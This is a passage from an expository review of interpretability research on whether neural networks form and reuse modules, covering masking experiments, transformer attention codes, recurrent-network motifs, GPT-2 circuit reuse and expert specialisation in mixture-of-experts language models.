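Researchers can also look for modules after training and then test what they do. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) did this in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* with small networks that move an agent around a grid. In one environment, the agent has to reach a goal in a three-dimensional grid while avoiding moving obstacles.

They first encouraged the network to form modules by giving each neuron a position on a flat map and penalising connections between distant neurons more than those between close ones. During training, a program also swapped neurons' positions to shorten the important connections, and later removed the weakest connections. A second program then divided the network into groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. To decide which groups to merge, it also checked whether connected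 neurons tended to be active together.

In the three-dimensional grid, this produced three modules. Soligo and colleagues disabled each one by setting all its parameters to −50 and recorded how the agent moved.

| Disabled module | Up or down | Left or right | Forward or backward | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 43% | 36% | 77% |
| Module 0 | 41% | 53% | 6% | 40% |
| Module 1 | 23% | 6% | 71% | 45% |
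| Module 2 | 6% | 23% | 71% | 53% |

Each module controls movement along one axis, but this test alone doesn't show that a module computes which direction to move. If a module connects only to the forward and backward actions, making its output very negative will suppress those actions, whatever the module normally computes.

Reversing the sign of every parameter in a module is more informative. The agent then moved along that module's axis 84% to 97% of the time but reached the goal in only 9% to 39% of its attempts. This would be expected if the module normally steers the agent towards the goal and now steers it away. Each module is also wired to receive mainly the coordinates for its own axis, which supports this interpretation.

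Dividing the network this cleanly lowered its success rate. By the time the modules emerged, the rate had fallen by about 12% on average in the two environments with moving obstacles, but by less than 1% in a third, where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. There, a lightly penalised network succeeded 99% of the time, but disabling its left-right module only reduced left and right moves from 50% to 28%. A heavily penalised network succeeded 94% of the time, and disabling the same kind of module reduced these moves from 49% to 3%.

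Soligo and colleagues tested the modules on the tasks that had produced them, so they did not find out whether a module does the same job in a new task. Their work on Pong suggests how its job could change. The opponent in their version of the game always tries to keep its paddle level with the ball, so "follow the ball" and "follow the opponent" are nearly the same strategy. The trained network relied heavily on the opponent's position, and either strategy would reasonably describe its only module. Against an opponent that moved differently, the two strategies would require different moves, and the network could start missing the ball. Soligo and colleagues noticed the reliance on the opponent by looking at the network's connections. They retrained the network without the opponent's position, and it could still win every game.

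### Codes that predict operations on unseen tasks

Better evidence that functions survive reuse comes from transformers, the networks behind most language models. In an attention layer, each head computes a score for every pair of tokens. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, point out that one can rewrite what such a layer does to a token x as

(a₁M₁ + a₂M₂ + … + aₙMₙ)x,

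where aⱼ is the score from head j and Mⱼ is a fixed table of parameters belonging to that head. The layer then adds up the results over all the tokens it attends to. This has the same form as the teacher's mixture of modules, except that the network chooses a new mixture for each pair of tokens. The list of scores (a₁, …, aₙ) is a short code that specifies the operation, and the same code always specifies the same operation in that layer.

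To see whether the network reuses codes, Schug and colleagues trained transformers on fuzzy logic, in which variables take values between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. With x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, for example, "x₁ and not x₂" is the smaller of 0.7 and 0.6, which is 0.6. Each task joined several such terms with "or". The network received example inputs and outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. The experimenters kept some combinations of terms out of training but included every term in at least one training task.

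With enough examples, the transformers could solve the new combinations. Schug and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict which terms a task contained from the attention scores at the final token. It worked on combinations that were not in the transformers' training data, so the codes for familiar terms carried over to new tasks. The reuse argument depends on this kind of regularity, and here it appeared in a network whose designers had not assigned a function to any head.

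A classifier can show that the scores contain information about a term without showing that the network uses that information to compute the term. Schug and colleagues looked for more direct support by changing the attention layer so that each code could specify a more complex, nonlinear operation. If the network solves new tasks by recombining operations, this change should help it solve them, and the modified network lost less accuracy as they withheld more combinations. None of their networks could solve tasks made entirely from terms that were missing in training.

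*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) reuses a learned function on other problems. A hypernetwork takes a few solved puzzles, in which a hidden rule such as mirroring transforms a row of coloured cells, and generates the parameters of a small specialist network. The experiment keeps these parameters fixed and tests the specialist on other puzzles with the same rule. The specialists also worked on those puzzles, so their parameters contained more than the answers to the original examples. But when the puzzles combined rules in new ways, the system solved almost none of them exactly.

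## Do networks reuse a module whenever two tasks share a subproblem?

A 0 in a task–module matrix is less informative the more often networks relearn an operation they already have. Suppose two tasks have a 50% chance of sharing a subproblem, and that tasks that don't share one have no modules in common 90% of the time. If networks reuse a module in 95% of the cases where tasks share a subproblem, then finding no shared module lowers the probability of a shared subproblem from 50% to about 5%. If they reuse one in only 25% of those cases, the probability falls only to about 45%.

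### Finding the part of a network that does a job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for this kind of sharing in ordinary networks, which have no designed modules. They therefore had to find the parts first. They train a network on a whole problem, freeze it, and then learn a mask that keeps only the parameters needed for one piece of the problem. Each parameter wᵢ becomes bᵢwᵢ, where bᵢ is 1 (keep) or 0 (remove), and

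probability that bᵢ = 1 is 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ)),

mask loss = loss on the piece + α(l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ).

Training changes only the numbers lᵢ, not the parameters. Every parameter starts with a 90% chance of staying, and the second term of the loss lowers that chance unless the piece needs the parameter. After training, the mask keeps the parameters whose chance is above one half. Csordás and colleagues allow only 0 and 1 in the mask because fractional values could rescale the parameters and so create a new function.

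If α is too small, the masks keep unnecessary parameters, and two pieces seem to share more parameters than they do. If α is too large, the masks lose essential parameters. Csordás and colleagues raised α until accuracy on the whole problem began to fall, then lowered it slightly.

The experiments tested whether a network uses different parts for very different functions and the same part whenever it needs the same function.

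For the first property, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, with an extra input specifying which one to perform. With only the parameters in the addition mask, a feedforward network (one that passes its input through the layers once) added perfectly but got no multiplications right, mostly because it added the numbers anyway. When they removed those parameters instead, it got 13% of additions and 69% of multiplications right. The operations were much less separate in an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, which got 2% of additions and 6% of multiplications right after the same kind of removal. So there was some specialisation, but it was far from complete.

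### Two adders where one would do

The tests gave less support for the second property, module reuse. In the double-addition task, a network receives four numbers and has to output a + b and c + d. The two sums use separate input and output units but are otherwise the same problem, so one adder could handle both. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, because it could not have used one adder for both pairs at once.

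The masks for the two sums had little in common. The table shows the network's accuracy after Csordás and colleagues removed one sum's parameters from the hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output. Guessing would get 1% right.

| Network | Hidden parameters removed | a + b correct | c + d correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 7% | 62% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 63% | 8% |
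| LSTM | Those for a + b | 16% | 97% |
| LSTM | Those for c + d | 99% | 16% |

The networks had evidently learned addition twice, once for each pair. To test whether the method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output parameters over the other's, which made the two pairs equivalent for the hidden layers. The masks then showed almost perfect sharing in those layers.

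A further check complicates this result. In the table, the input and output layers had their own masks, which kept what the whole task needed. When the experimenters left those two layers complete and removed either sum's hidden parameters, the networks still got both sums about 90% correct. The networks seem to contain several overlapping ways to add, like the backup heads in GPT-2, and masking keeps one that is sufficient. Csordás and colleagues say the cause is unclear.

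### Scrambled digits

The double-addition networks learned both sums together, so strictly speaking they had no earlier task to reuse anything from. Csordás and colleagues also trained a network on 11 tasks in sequence. After each task, they froze the parameters in its mask and reset the rest, much as PathNet does with its paths. Every task was to recognise handwritten digits, but with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. They gave the network a new first layer for each task, which could undo the scrambling, so the network could have reused all its later layers.

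The network shared less than 20% of them while it had spare capacity. Sharing rose only as the free parameters ran out, beginning with the last layer, which is the smallest. A matrix for these tasks would therefore have been misleading. Early tasks that differ only in their first step would have looked nearly unrelated, while later tasks would have overlapped more, mainly because the network had few free parameters left.

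Csordás and colleagues could force much more sharing by starting each new mask with an 88% chance of keeping parameters that earlier tasks used and a 27% chance of keeping unused ones. But this requires knowing beforehand that the tasks have something in common.

### Separate parameters for "jump twice"

Relearning can also occur within a single task. SCAN is a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into a sequence of moves. In one split, "jump" appears only by itself in the training set, and the test set contains longer commands that use it. Networks usually fail this test, possibly because they have seen too little of "jump" to treat it like other verbs.

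To rule that out as the whole explanation, Csordás and colleagues first trained networks on commands of every kind, including "jump twice". They then froze the networks and learned masks from the restricted training set. If a network had one general procedure for doing something twice, the parameters needed for "walk twice" and for "jump" should be enough for "jump twice". But the masked networks did much worse on the longer "jump" commands. In an LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the last layer's parameters for producing the "jump" move.

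Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to recognise patterns that call for a "jump" instead of learning reusable rules. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the mask itself, which discards anything the restricted commands don't need, and that could include useful redundancy in a general rule. But masks learned on easy mathematics problems were also less accurate on hard ones that follow the same rules. Explaining such a network's answer to "jump twice" by its earlier success with "jump" and "twice" would probably misdescribe how it produced the answer.

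### Why sharing is difficult

Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks rarely reuse a module because moving information to and from it is hard. To add c and d with the adder it learned for a and b, a network has to put c and d into the form that adder takes, then send the result somewhere else. In an ordinary layer, the same parameters both move numbers and transform them, and training rarely finds settings that move them unchanged, so learning a second adder is easier. This fits their finding that sharing depended more on whether two functions used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same function.

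Designing a network with modules doesn't guarantee that it will reuse them. If modules communicate through one long list of numbers, and a module has learned to read its operands from certain positions in that list, the network needs another copy of the module to operate on numbers stored elsewhere. Transformers have a related limit. One part of a transformer can compute both products in a × b + c × d, but a × b × c needs the first product before the second multiplication can start, so a later layer must have its own multiplier. Experts in a language model have the same limit when each belongs to a single layer. Zhmoginov and colleagues' network avoids this layer limit because it can run any module in any layer.

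In *Block-Operations*, Dietz and Klakow (2024) built a network that can move information without changing it. It divides the numbers in each layer into blocks of equal size. A component called a Multiplexer fills each output block with a weighted average of the input blocks, so a weight of 1 on a single block copies it exactly. Gates then determine how much of each block to replace with newly computed numbers.

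In a single-digit version of double addition, networks learned the first sum from all pairs of digits but the second only from pairs with one low and one high digit. A network that uses one adder for both sums should also handle the pairs missing from the second. Feedforward networks got none of these missing pairs right. The block networks averaged 20.5%, and 25 of 240 got every one right. With the most favourable settings, 9 of 12 did. So a design intended to encourage sharing made it possible, but most networks still didn't fully achieve it.

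Sharing is unusually easy to see in these networks. Dietz and Klakow inspected a small network that handled the missing pairs well, and its routing depended on only 15 numbers. The irrelevant pair had weights of 0 and the two relevant digits had weights of 0.5 each, so the network averaged the relevant digits' codes. Averaging loses the digits' order, but addition doesn't depend on it.

### Two ways to read a rearranged digit

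Dietz and Klakow's other test also scrambles images of digits, but the scrambling is easier to undo. They cut each image into four strips and put the strips in one of eight orders. For some orders, they left one digit out of the training set. A network could learn each order separately, or it could restore the strips to a common order and then recognise the digit. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best networks of each kind.

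| Network | After 25,000 training steps | After 250,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Transformer | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Block operations | 94.5% | 98.5% |

The final scores of the transformers and the block networks differ by less than a point, but their routing weights show that they solved the problem differently. Block networks that did well rearranged the strips in their first layer, so later layers received the same arrangement whatever the original order. The transformers apparently averaged the four strips, which gives the same result for every order, and learned to recognise digits from the average. Only the block networks split the task into the two subtasks a person would see in it, reordering the strips and recognising the digit.

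The number of block networks that rearranged the strips kept growing long after step 25,000, by which point all the networks had stopped improving on their training images. When Dietz and Klakow pushed the routing towards the right arrangement for just the first 300 steps, the networks reached 98.4% by step 25,000. Whether a network shares a part can therefore depend on how long it was trained and what happened early in training, as well as on the tasks.

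### Modules that fail to match the rules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, asked whether networks with designed modules find the right division of work when one certainly exists. They generated data from between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest version, an example consists of two inputs and a label c that names the rule, and the correct output is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂,

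with different values of α and β for each rule. They gave each network as many modules as there were rules, so that it could use one for each. Altogether they trained about 20,000 networks, including versions with attention and recurrent modules.

Two of their measures show how the division can go wrong. Suppose there are R equally common rules and p(m) is the share of the work that module m receives. Then

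collapse = 1 − R × (smallest p(m)),

lack of specialisation = 1 − I / log R,

where I is the mutual information between rules and modules, a measure of how much one learns about which module is active by knowing the rule. Both measures are 0 in the ideal case. Here are three ways in which four modules could handle four rules:

| Division of work | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
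| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 |
| Two rules share a module and one module is idle | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module does a quarter of the work on every rule | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows why using the modules evenly is not evidence of specialisation. In the middle row, two different rules have the same 1 in the matrix, so a reader would see a relation that doesn't exist.

Mittal and colleagues compared learned routing with ideal routing, in which they assigned one module to each rule. Ideal routing usually gave the best performance, and its advantage grew with the number of rules. Networks that learned their routing had more collapse and less specialisation as the number of rules increased. Letting the router see only the label c helped only a little. Data wasn't scarce either, because every training step used new examples. The modular networks could represent the ideal division, but training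 didn't find it.

The comparison may somewhat understate how well learned routing can work, because Mittal and colleagues used generic training settings throughout. They suggest that additions such as a penalty for uneven use of the modules might help. But real tasks don't come with a label that names the rule.

### Shared parts in networks without modules

Some networks without designed modules share parts extensively across tasks. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied recurrent networks that learned up to 15 tasks modelled on animal experiments. In one task, the network receives a direction, waits, and then responds in that direction. In another, it must respond in the opposite direction.

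A recurrent network repeatedly updates its state, the outputs of all its units. For a given constant input, the network usually has fixed points, states that the update leaves unchanged. If nearby states move towards a fixed point, the network can use it as a memory. To remember a direction, the networks formed a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. Driscoll and colleagues call such a structure and the activity around it a dynamical motif.

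To find out whether two tasks use the same motif, they gradually changed the input that specifies the task:

input = (1 − α) × input for task A + α × input for task B,

with α going from 0 to 1 in small steps. If the relevant fixed points move smoothly from their positions in task A to those in task B, the tasks share the motif. The two memory tasks shared a ring in this sense. But a task with a delayed response in the opposite direction and one with an immediate response in the same direction did not share the motif that processes the stimulus, since the relevant fixed point jumped partway through. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that some other path between the inputs might have joined the two.

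Silencing groups of units supported this account. Without one group, for example, the network did worse only on tasks with a delayed response. Driscoll and colleagues also report that after an initial phase of learning, networks learned new tasks quickly by reusing motifs in new arrangements.

They expected larger networks to share less, as Csordás and colleagues' results would also suggest. But networks nearly ten times the size, trained without noise, still shared motifs. The inputs and outputs may explain the difference. All 15 tasks used the same channels for the stimulus and the response, so the network didn't have to move information to a new place before reusing a motif. The common channels can't be the whole explanation, because some tasks used them without sharing motifs.

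A list of active units would not always have shown that two tasks shared a motif. When units could only have positive outputs, each motif tended to occupy its own group of units. When outputs could be anywhere between −1 and 1, Driscoll and colleagues found similar motifs, but these no longer lined up with particular units.

### The same attention heads in two language tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model completes a sentence about two people, such as Mary and John, by naming the one who receives something. In the second, the model reads a list of three objects with their colours and names the colour of one. To find which attention heads matter, they replaced a head's output with its output on a slightly different text and measured the effect on the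 answer. They then worked backwards to find the heads that influence those heads.

Of the 32 heads that were important for at least one of the tasks, 25 (78%) were important for both. Four others mattered only for the names and three only for the colours, so overlap is measured here as in the four-module example. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, and random sets of 29 and 28 would share about two. A better comparison is with a circuit that other researchers had found in a smaller GPT-2 for a different task, judging which of two numbers is greater. Merullo and colleagues say this circuit had essentially no heads or behaviours in common with the circuit for names. But the 78% depends on where one draws the line between important and unimportant heads, and they admit they have no exact way to measure overlap.

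The shared heads also do similar work. In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has occurred before, and later "mover" heads copy a word from the text into the answer. Between these steps, the name task uses "inhibition" heads to steer the mover heads away from one name, while the colour task uses other heads to pass them information about which object the question is about.

The inhibition heads are also active on the colour task, where the model got only 49.6% of the colours right. They attend to the colours without favouring the wrong ones, and replacing their output slightly improved the model's preference for the right answer. Someone who saw only a record of which heads were active could easily conclude that the model was ruling out wrong colours, although this step was failing.

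Merullo and colleagues then forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours: the three inhibition heads and one head that directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, but this figure doesn't measure what the model can do by itself, because the experimenters had to know the right answer. After they corrected the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names. This result is more informative because it shows that the connection between the two kinds of head works in both tasks, even though the model doesn't use it well in one of them.

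Other researchers have since found partial sharing. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes work by Nainani and colleagues in which the circuit for names carried over to reworded prompts but gained extra input connections. In the paper's own experiments, heads selected on a symbolic version of a task also had effects on a version in ordinary language. Both versions require a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may handle the answer and not the reasoning behind it. The paper advises against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

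### Whether sharing requires designed modules

These results suggest that networks can share parts between tasks without designed modules. GPT-2 and Driscoll and colleagues' recurrent networks do so, while many of Mittal and colleagues' modular networks failed to give each rule its own module. Designed modules can still make sharing more likely, as they did for Dietz and Klakow, and they make it much easier to observe. Dietz and Klakow could read one network's routing from 15 numbers, whereas Merullo and colleagues had to trace the effects of attention heads one at a time.

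A low overlap score is weak evidence that two tasks are unrelated, particularly if the network had plenty of spare capacity or the tasks used different inputs and outputs. To check whether the network learned the same computation again in new modules, a researcher can run the old and new modules on the same inputs and compare their outputs. But this could fail in cases like the double-addition networks, because two adders that receive their numbers in different forms may give unrelated outputs on the same input. The researcher would first have to translate between the forms, a step the networks themselves had difficulty learning.

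## What does expert usage reveal in large language models?

A mixture-of-experts language model produces an enormous usage record, because its routers make a new choice for every token in every layer. OLMoE, a small open model that researchers often study, has 16 layers of 64 experts each and runs eight of the 64 for each token. The router's scores, h₁ to hₙ, depend on the token's representation x, a list of numbers that also carries information about the words before it. To weight the outputs of the k experts it runs, the router converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

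gᵢ = e^hᵢ / (e^h₁ + … + e^hₙ).

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer's output is 0.64E₁(x) + 0.24E₂(x), where Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes. Some models first rescale the two weights so they add up to 1.

A router that picks two of four experts has six possible choices. OLMoE's routers pick eight of 64, which allows about 4.4 billion choices in each layer and about 10^154 paths through all 16 layers. Nobody can interpret these paths one by one, so researchers usually count how often each expert is active on a collection of text.

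The counts depend on context as well as on individual words. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* gives the example of "bank" in a small model that runs four of 1,024 experts at a time. At the first of three routing steps, "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "bank" in "The central bank" shared only one expert.

### Experts without an earlier task

Experts usually train together on mixed text, so there may be no earlier task to relate a new one to when arguing for reuse. Even the make-up of that text can be unclear. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) lists the domains, or kinds of text, in possible data sources for studying routing, and its entry for a typical language model's training mix is "unknown".

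Researchers can instead run the finished model on labelled texts and count how often each kind of text uses each expert. This relates a new task to texts chosen after training. The link is weaker than in a progressive network or PathNet, because an expert that is active on legal documents didn't necessarily learn its function from them. The task may also not be new, since the training data could have contained many examples like it.

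### Which texts use the same experts

*MoE-Sieve* (Manzoni, 2026) counted expert use in three models on ten datasets. For OLMoE, it took the 16 most-used experts in each layer for each dataset and measured the overlap between datasets as in the four-module example. The last column converts the average overlaps into approximate numbers of shared experts.

| Datasets | Content | Overlap | Shared experts out of 16 |
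|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP and CodeAlpaca | Programming | 0.83 | 14 or 15 |
| PIQA and HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.61 | 12 |
| ARC-Challenge and MMLU | Exam questions | 0.60 | 12 |
| Spider and CodeAlpaca | Database queries, programming | 0.52 | 11 |
| Spider and Wikitext | Database queries, encyclopedia articles | 0.16 | 4 |
| MBPP and Wikitext | Programming, encyclopedia articles | 0.13 | 4 |

Two random sets of 16 experts out of 64 would share four on average, for an overlap of about 0.14. Programming text and encyclopedia articles therefore share about as many busy experts as expected by chance, while the two programming datasets share nearly all of them. The lists are also stable, since counting on a random tenth of the text gave almost the same 16 experts.

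It is harder to say what the related datasets have in common. ARC-Challenge and MMLU are both multiple-choice tests, so they might share experts because of their format. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that format affects which neurons inside experts are most important. The most important neurons for multiple-choice questions overlapped by only 35% with those for open-ended text on the same subject, compared with 61% to 67% for different samples in the same format.

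In another model, gpt-oss-20b, expert use varied much less with the kind of text. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) ran about 10 million tokens through the model from 16 collections, including scientific papers, legal documents and code. For each expert and collection, they divided the collection's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If code made up 10% of the text and 20% of an expert's tokens, the ratio would be 2. A few experts had a much higher ratio for one collection, but most ratios were close to 1. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) likewise argues that a "standing committee" of the same experts is used in every domain.

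Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. A list of the 16 busiest experts doesn't show how much busier they are than the rest, so small differences in use can produce very different lists. But this can't explain everything in OLMoE, where the busiest quarter of the experts handled 53% of the work on average. The models probably differ as well.

### Evidence that experts have clear jobs

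Counting the tokens an expert receives doesn't show what the expert does with them. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked inside the experts of several models and argue that these experts are fairly easy to interpret.

Herbst and colleagues began with individual neurons. An expert computes a list of intermediate numbers before its final output, and each number is one neuron's activity. They tested whether a few neurons are enough to detect a concept, using 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX (a typesetting language), code and ordinary text. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. They then picked the k neurons whose average activity differed most between examples and non-examples, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If the classifier works well with k = 1, a single neuron is a good detector of the concept, but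 if it needs 64 neurons, the network has probably spread the concept over many of them.

Across 12 models, single neurons in experts were usually better detectors than those in dense models, which run the same block on every token. OLMoE's neurons were better detectors than those of a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token. The advantage was larger in models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6% of its experts, did better than Mixtral, which activates 25%.

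However, the comparison favours mixtures of experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues report the best result for each concept anywhere in the network. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while a dense model has only one block per layer, so some of the advantage could come from having more candidates. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, and they acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter. If 90% of those tokens are examples of the concept and the experimenters don't rebalance the sample, a classifier that labels every token as an example gets an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neurons.

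Herbst and colleagues then asked a language model to describe whole experts. For each expert, the model received the 20 passages in which the expert's weighted output was largest, along with words the expert was promoting there. Another language model used the description to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were. They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of two other models. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8.

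According to these descriptions, experts specialise in narrow operations rather than broad subjects. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX. One in an early layer completes chemical names after endings such as "-amine", and another continues patent and legal documents. Even narrower experts include one in Qwen3 that responds to the administrative geography of Iran and one in OLMoE that completes rule terms in role-playing games, such as "Damage Reduction" for "DR".

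To test whether these experts affect the output, the study used the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts to write new sentences. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should become active at "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. But only eight experts run in each layer, so almost any active expert qualifies unless it makes the word less likely. The result mainly shows that the descriptions predict when an expert will be active. The test didn't involve removing the experts, so it doesn't show that the model needs them.

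### Evidence that experts have many unrelated jobs

Lasy and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They point out that text contains far more fine-grained topics and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them. Either related topics go to the same expert, which then has a broad subject, or each expert gets an unrelated collection. They expect unrelated collections for two reasons:

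- Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. An expert could handle both spices and C code, because few passages contain both.
- Load balancing can split up a subject, as Ruder and colleagues also point out, particularly when a training batch contains mostly text on that subject.

They tested this with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing. To find the features that lead the router to choose an expert, they calculated

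margin = the expert's score − the k-th highest score among the other experts.

The router picks an expert when its margin is positive. In the example with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the second expert has a margin of 1 − 0 = 1 and the third has a margin of 0 − 1 = −1. Lasy and colleagues estimated how much each feature raises an expert's margin, and preferred features that raise it mainly when the router picks that expert.

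They sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning and counted how many groups each expert's top 20 features fell into. If an expert had one subject, all 20 should fall into one group, whereas 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. Experts averaged 10.8 groups in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, so their features are less mixed than random ones but much more mixed than a single subject would be. One group may be too strict a standard, though, because a broad subject such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50.

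Some of the resulting descriptions are odd. One expert responds to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs", and another responds to both medical conditions and electronic components.

### Why the scores differ

Lasy and colleagues had a language model describe an expert using examples of the expert's top 45 features, including cases where the feature was present but the router did not pick the expert. They then tested how well the description predicted routing on new passages.

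| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

These F1 scores are lower than the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues report, but the tests differ. Suppose a description matches 80% of the passages where the expert is active and 20% of the others. With ten passages of each kind, its F1 score is 0.8. Lasy and colleagues used 15 active and 85 inactive passages per expert, because any one expert is active on only about an eighth of tokens. On those passages, the same description would have 12 correct matches and 17 false ones, and its F1 score would fall to 0.55. Lasy and colleagues also defined a match more strictly, while Herbst and colleagues chose active passages from those where the expert's output was largest.

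Looking only at the passages an expert responds to most strongly can also make it seem more specialised than it is. If an expert responds most strongly to LaTeX and more weakly to 20 other things, its top 20 passages may all contain LaTeX. A description based on those passages would fit them but leave out most of what the expert does.

RouterInterp's descriptions are far from complete. When a description predicted that an expert in gpt-oss-20b would be active, the prediction was right a little under half the time. A classifier that used the features directly had an F1 score of 0.73 in one layer of that model, so much of the routing information is lost when a language model turns the features into a readable paragraph.

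### How both accounts could be right

Herbst and colleagues' strongest evidence is about neurons, while Lasy and colleagues studied which tokens go to each expert. Even if each of an expert's thousand neurons had only one function, the expert as a whole could have hundreds of unrelated functions. Lasy and colleagues accept that an expert may be well organised internally even when the tokens that go to it cover many subjects.

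Zhou and colleagues' measurements support this. In six models, they scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight, and selected the top 6.25% for each of several kinds of text. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for different kinds. Randomly chosen sets of neurons would share about 6%.

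These neurons are spread unevenly over experts that serve several kinds of text. Zhou and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of text, between 13% and 23% of the experts had significantly more neurons important only for that kind than expected. Together, those experts held 66% to 83% of such neurons. Routers also tended to send them more of the matching text. So certain experts can be used more for medical text, for example, while still serving other kinds.

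The neuron rankings also changed during the main phase of training, while the ranking of whole experts stayed fairly stable. A usage record could therefore look the same at two stages of training even though different neurons inside the experts had become important. Later training, which adapts a model to uses such as chat, changed the neuron rankings very little.

The disagreement is also about whether an expert is dedicated to a task or only contributes to it. Lasy and colleagues mention studies in which researchers removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code, found experts that are more active on particular languages, or switched refusals on and off through a small set of experts. In their view, these studies show only that the experts contribute to those tasks. Spanish may be a small part of what an expert does, even if the expert is often active on Spanish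 text.

*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) gives a simple measure for separating the two claims. It takes how often the router picks an expert for one language and divides that by the sum of the expert's frequencies across all the languages tested. Suppose the router picks each of two experts for 40% of Spanish tokens. If it also picks the first for 40% of tokens in each of three other languages, that expert's result for Spanish is 25%. If it picks the second for only 2% in each, that expert's result is 87%. The router uses both equally often for Spanish, but only the second is close to exclusive to Spanish, and only among those four languages. The second expert may also be active on tables or computer code.

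If an expert has many unrelated jobs, its activity is weak evidence that it is doing any particular one. Reverse inference from brain scans has the same problem. For the reuse argument, this matters mainly when nobody knows what the text is about. An expert that handles both spices and C code is presumably handling spices when the text is a recipe, but that explanation depends on reading the recipe, and the usage record by itself adds little.

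Combinations of experts may be less ambiguous than single experts. Suppose one expert handles spices and C code, and another handles spices and film reviews. If both are active on the same token, the token probably relates to spices. Lasy and colleagues suggest that sets of experts, or paths through several layers, may be easier to interpret than single experts, but leave this for future work. Each layer has billions of possible sets, so researchers would have to group similar ones.

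### Changing experts to test their descriptions

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes experts that are about as simple as an expert can be. Each expert's matrices have rank one, so it reads a single number from the token's representation along one direction, transforms that number, and adds a fixed direction to the representation in proportion to the result. The model has eight layers of 1,024 such experts and 76 to 84 million parameters in total, which is tiny by current standards.

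The paper's own results don't support its claim that these experts are "monosemantic by construction". Ternovtsii and Bilak listed the ten words each expert promotes most strongly and inspected the lists by hand. About 15% of the experts had ten words from one clear category, such as "London, Paris, Berlin, Rome". Another 8% read one kind of thing and write another, for example reading verb stems and writing endings. About 12% mostly absorb common words and stray symbols, and the remaining 65% are moderately polysemantic. An expert that writes in only one direction can still promote a mixture of words, because many words lie partly along that direction.

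For some of the clear experts, Ternovtsii and Bilak changed the model and measured the effect:

- **Steering.** They pushed the router towards an expert for words about time, such as "before" and "after". Over 44 prompts, the median increase in the probability of such words was 321%. The push can also change which other experts run, so the whole increase may not come from that one expert.
- **Suppression.** Blocking one expert for time words lowered their probability by 34% on suitable prompts, and blocking one for place names lowered theirs by 23%. Blocking the chosen experts for numbers and for words like "moreover" did almost nothing, because the router rarely picked them on those prompts.
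- **Rewriting.** Replacing the place-name expert's output direction lowered the probability of place names by 46% and had no effect on unrelated prompts.

Rewriting is the most direct test of what an expert contributes because it doesn't change the router's choice in that layer. The control for suppression is weaker. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but a random expert out of 1,024 would hardly ever have been active. Blocking a different active expert would test whether the loss of time words is specific to the time expert.

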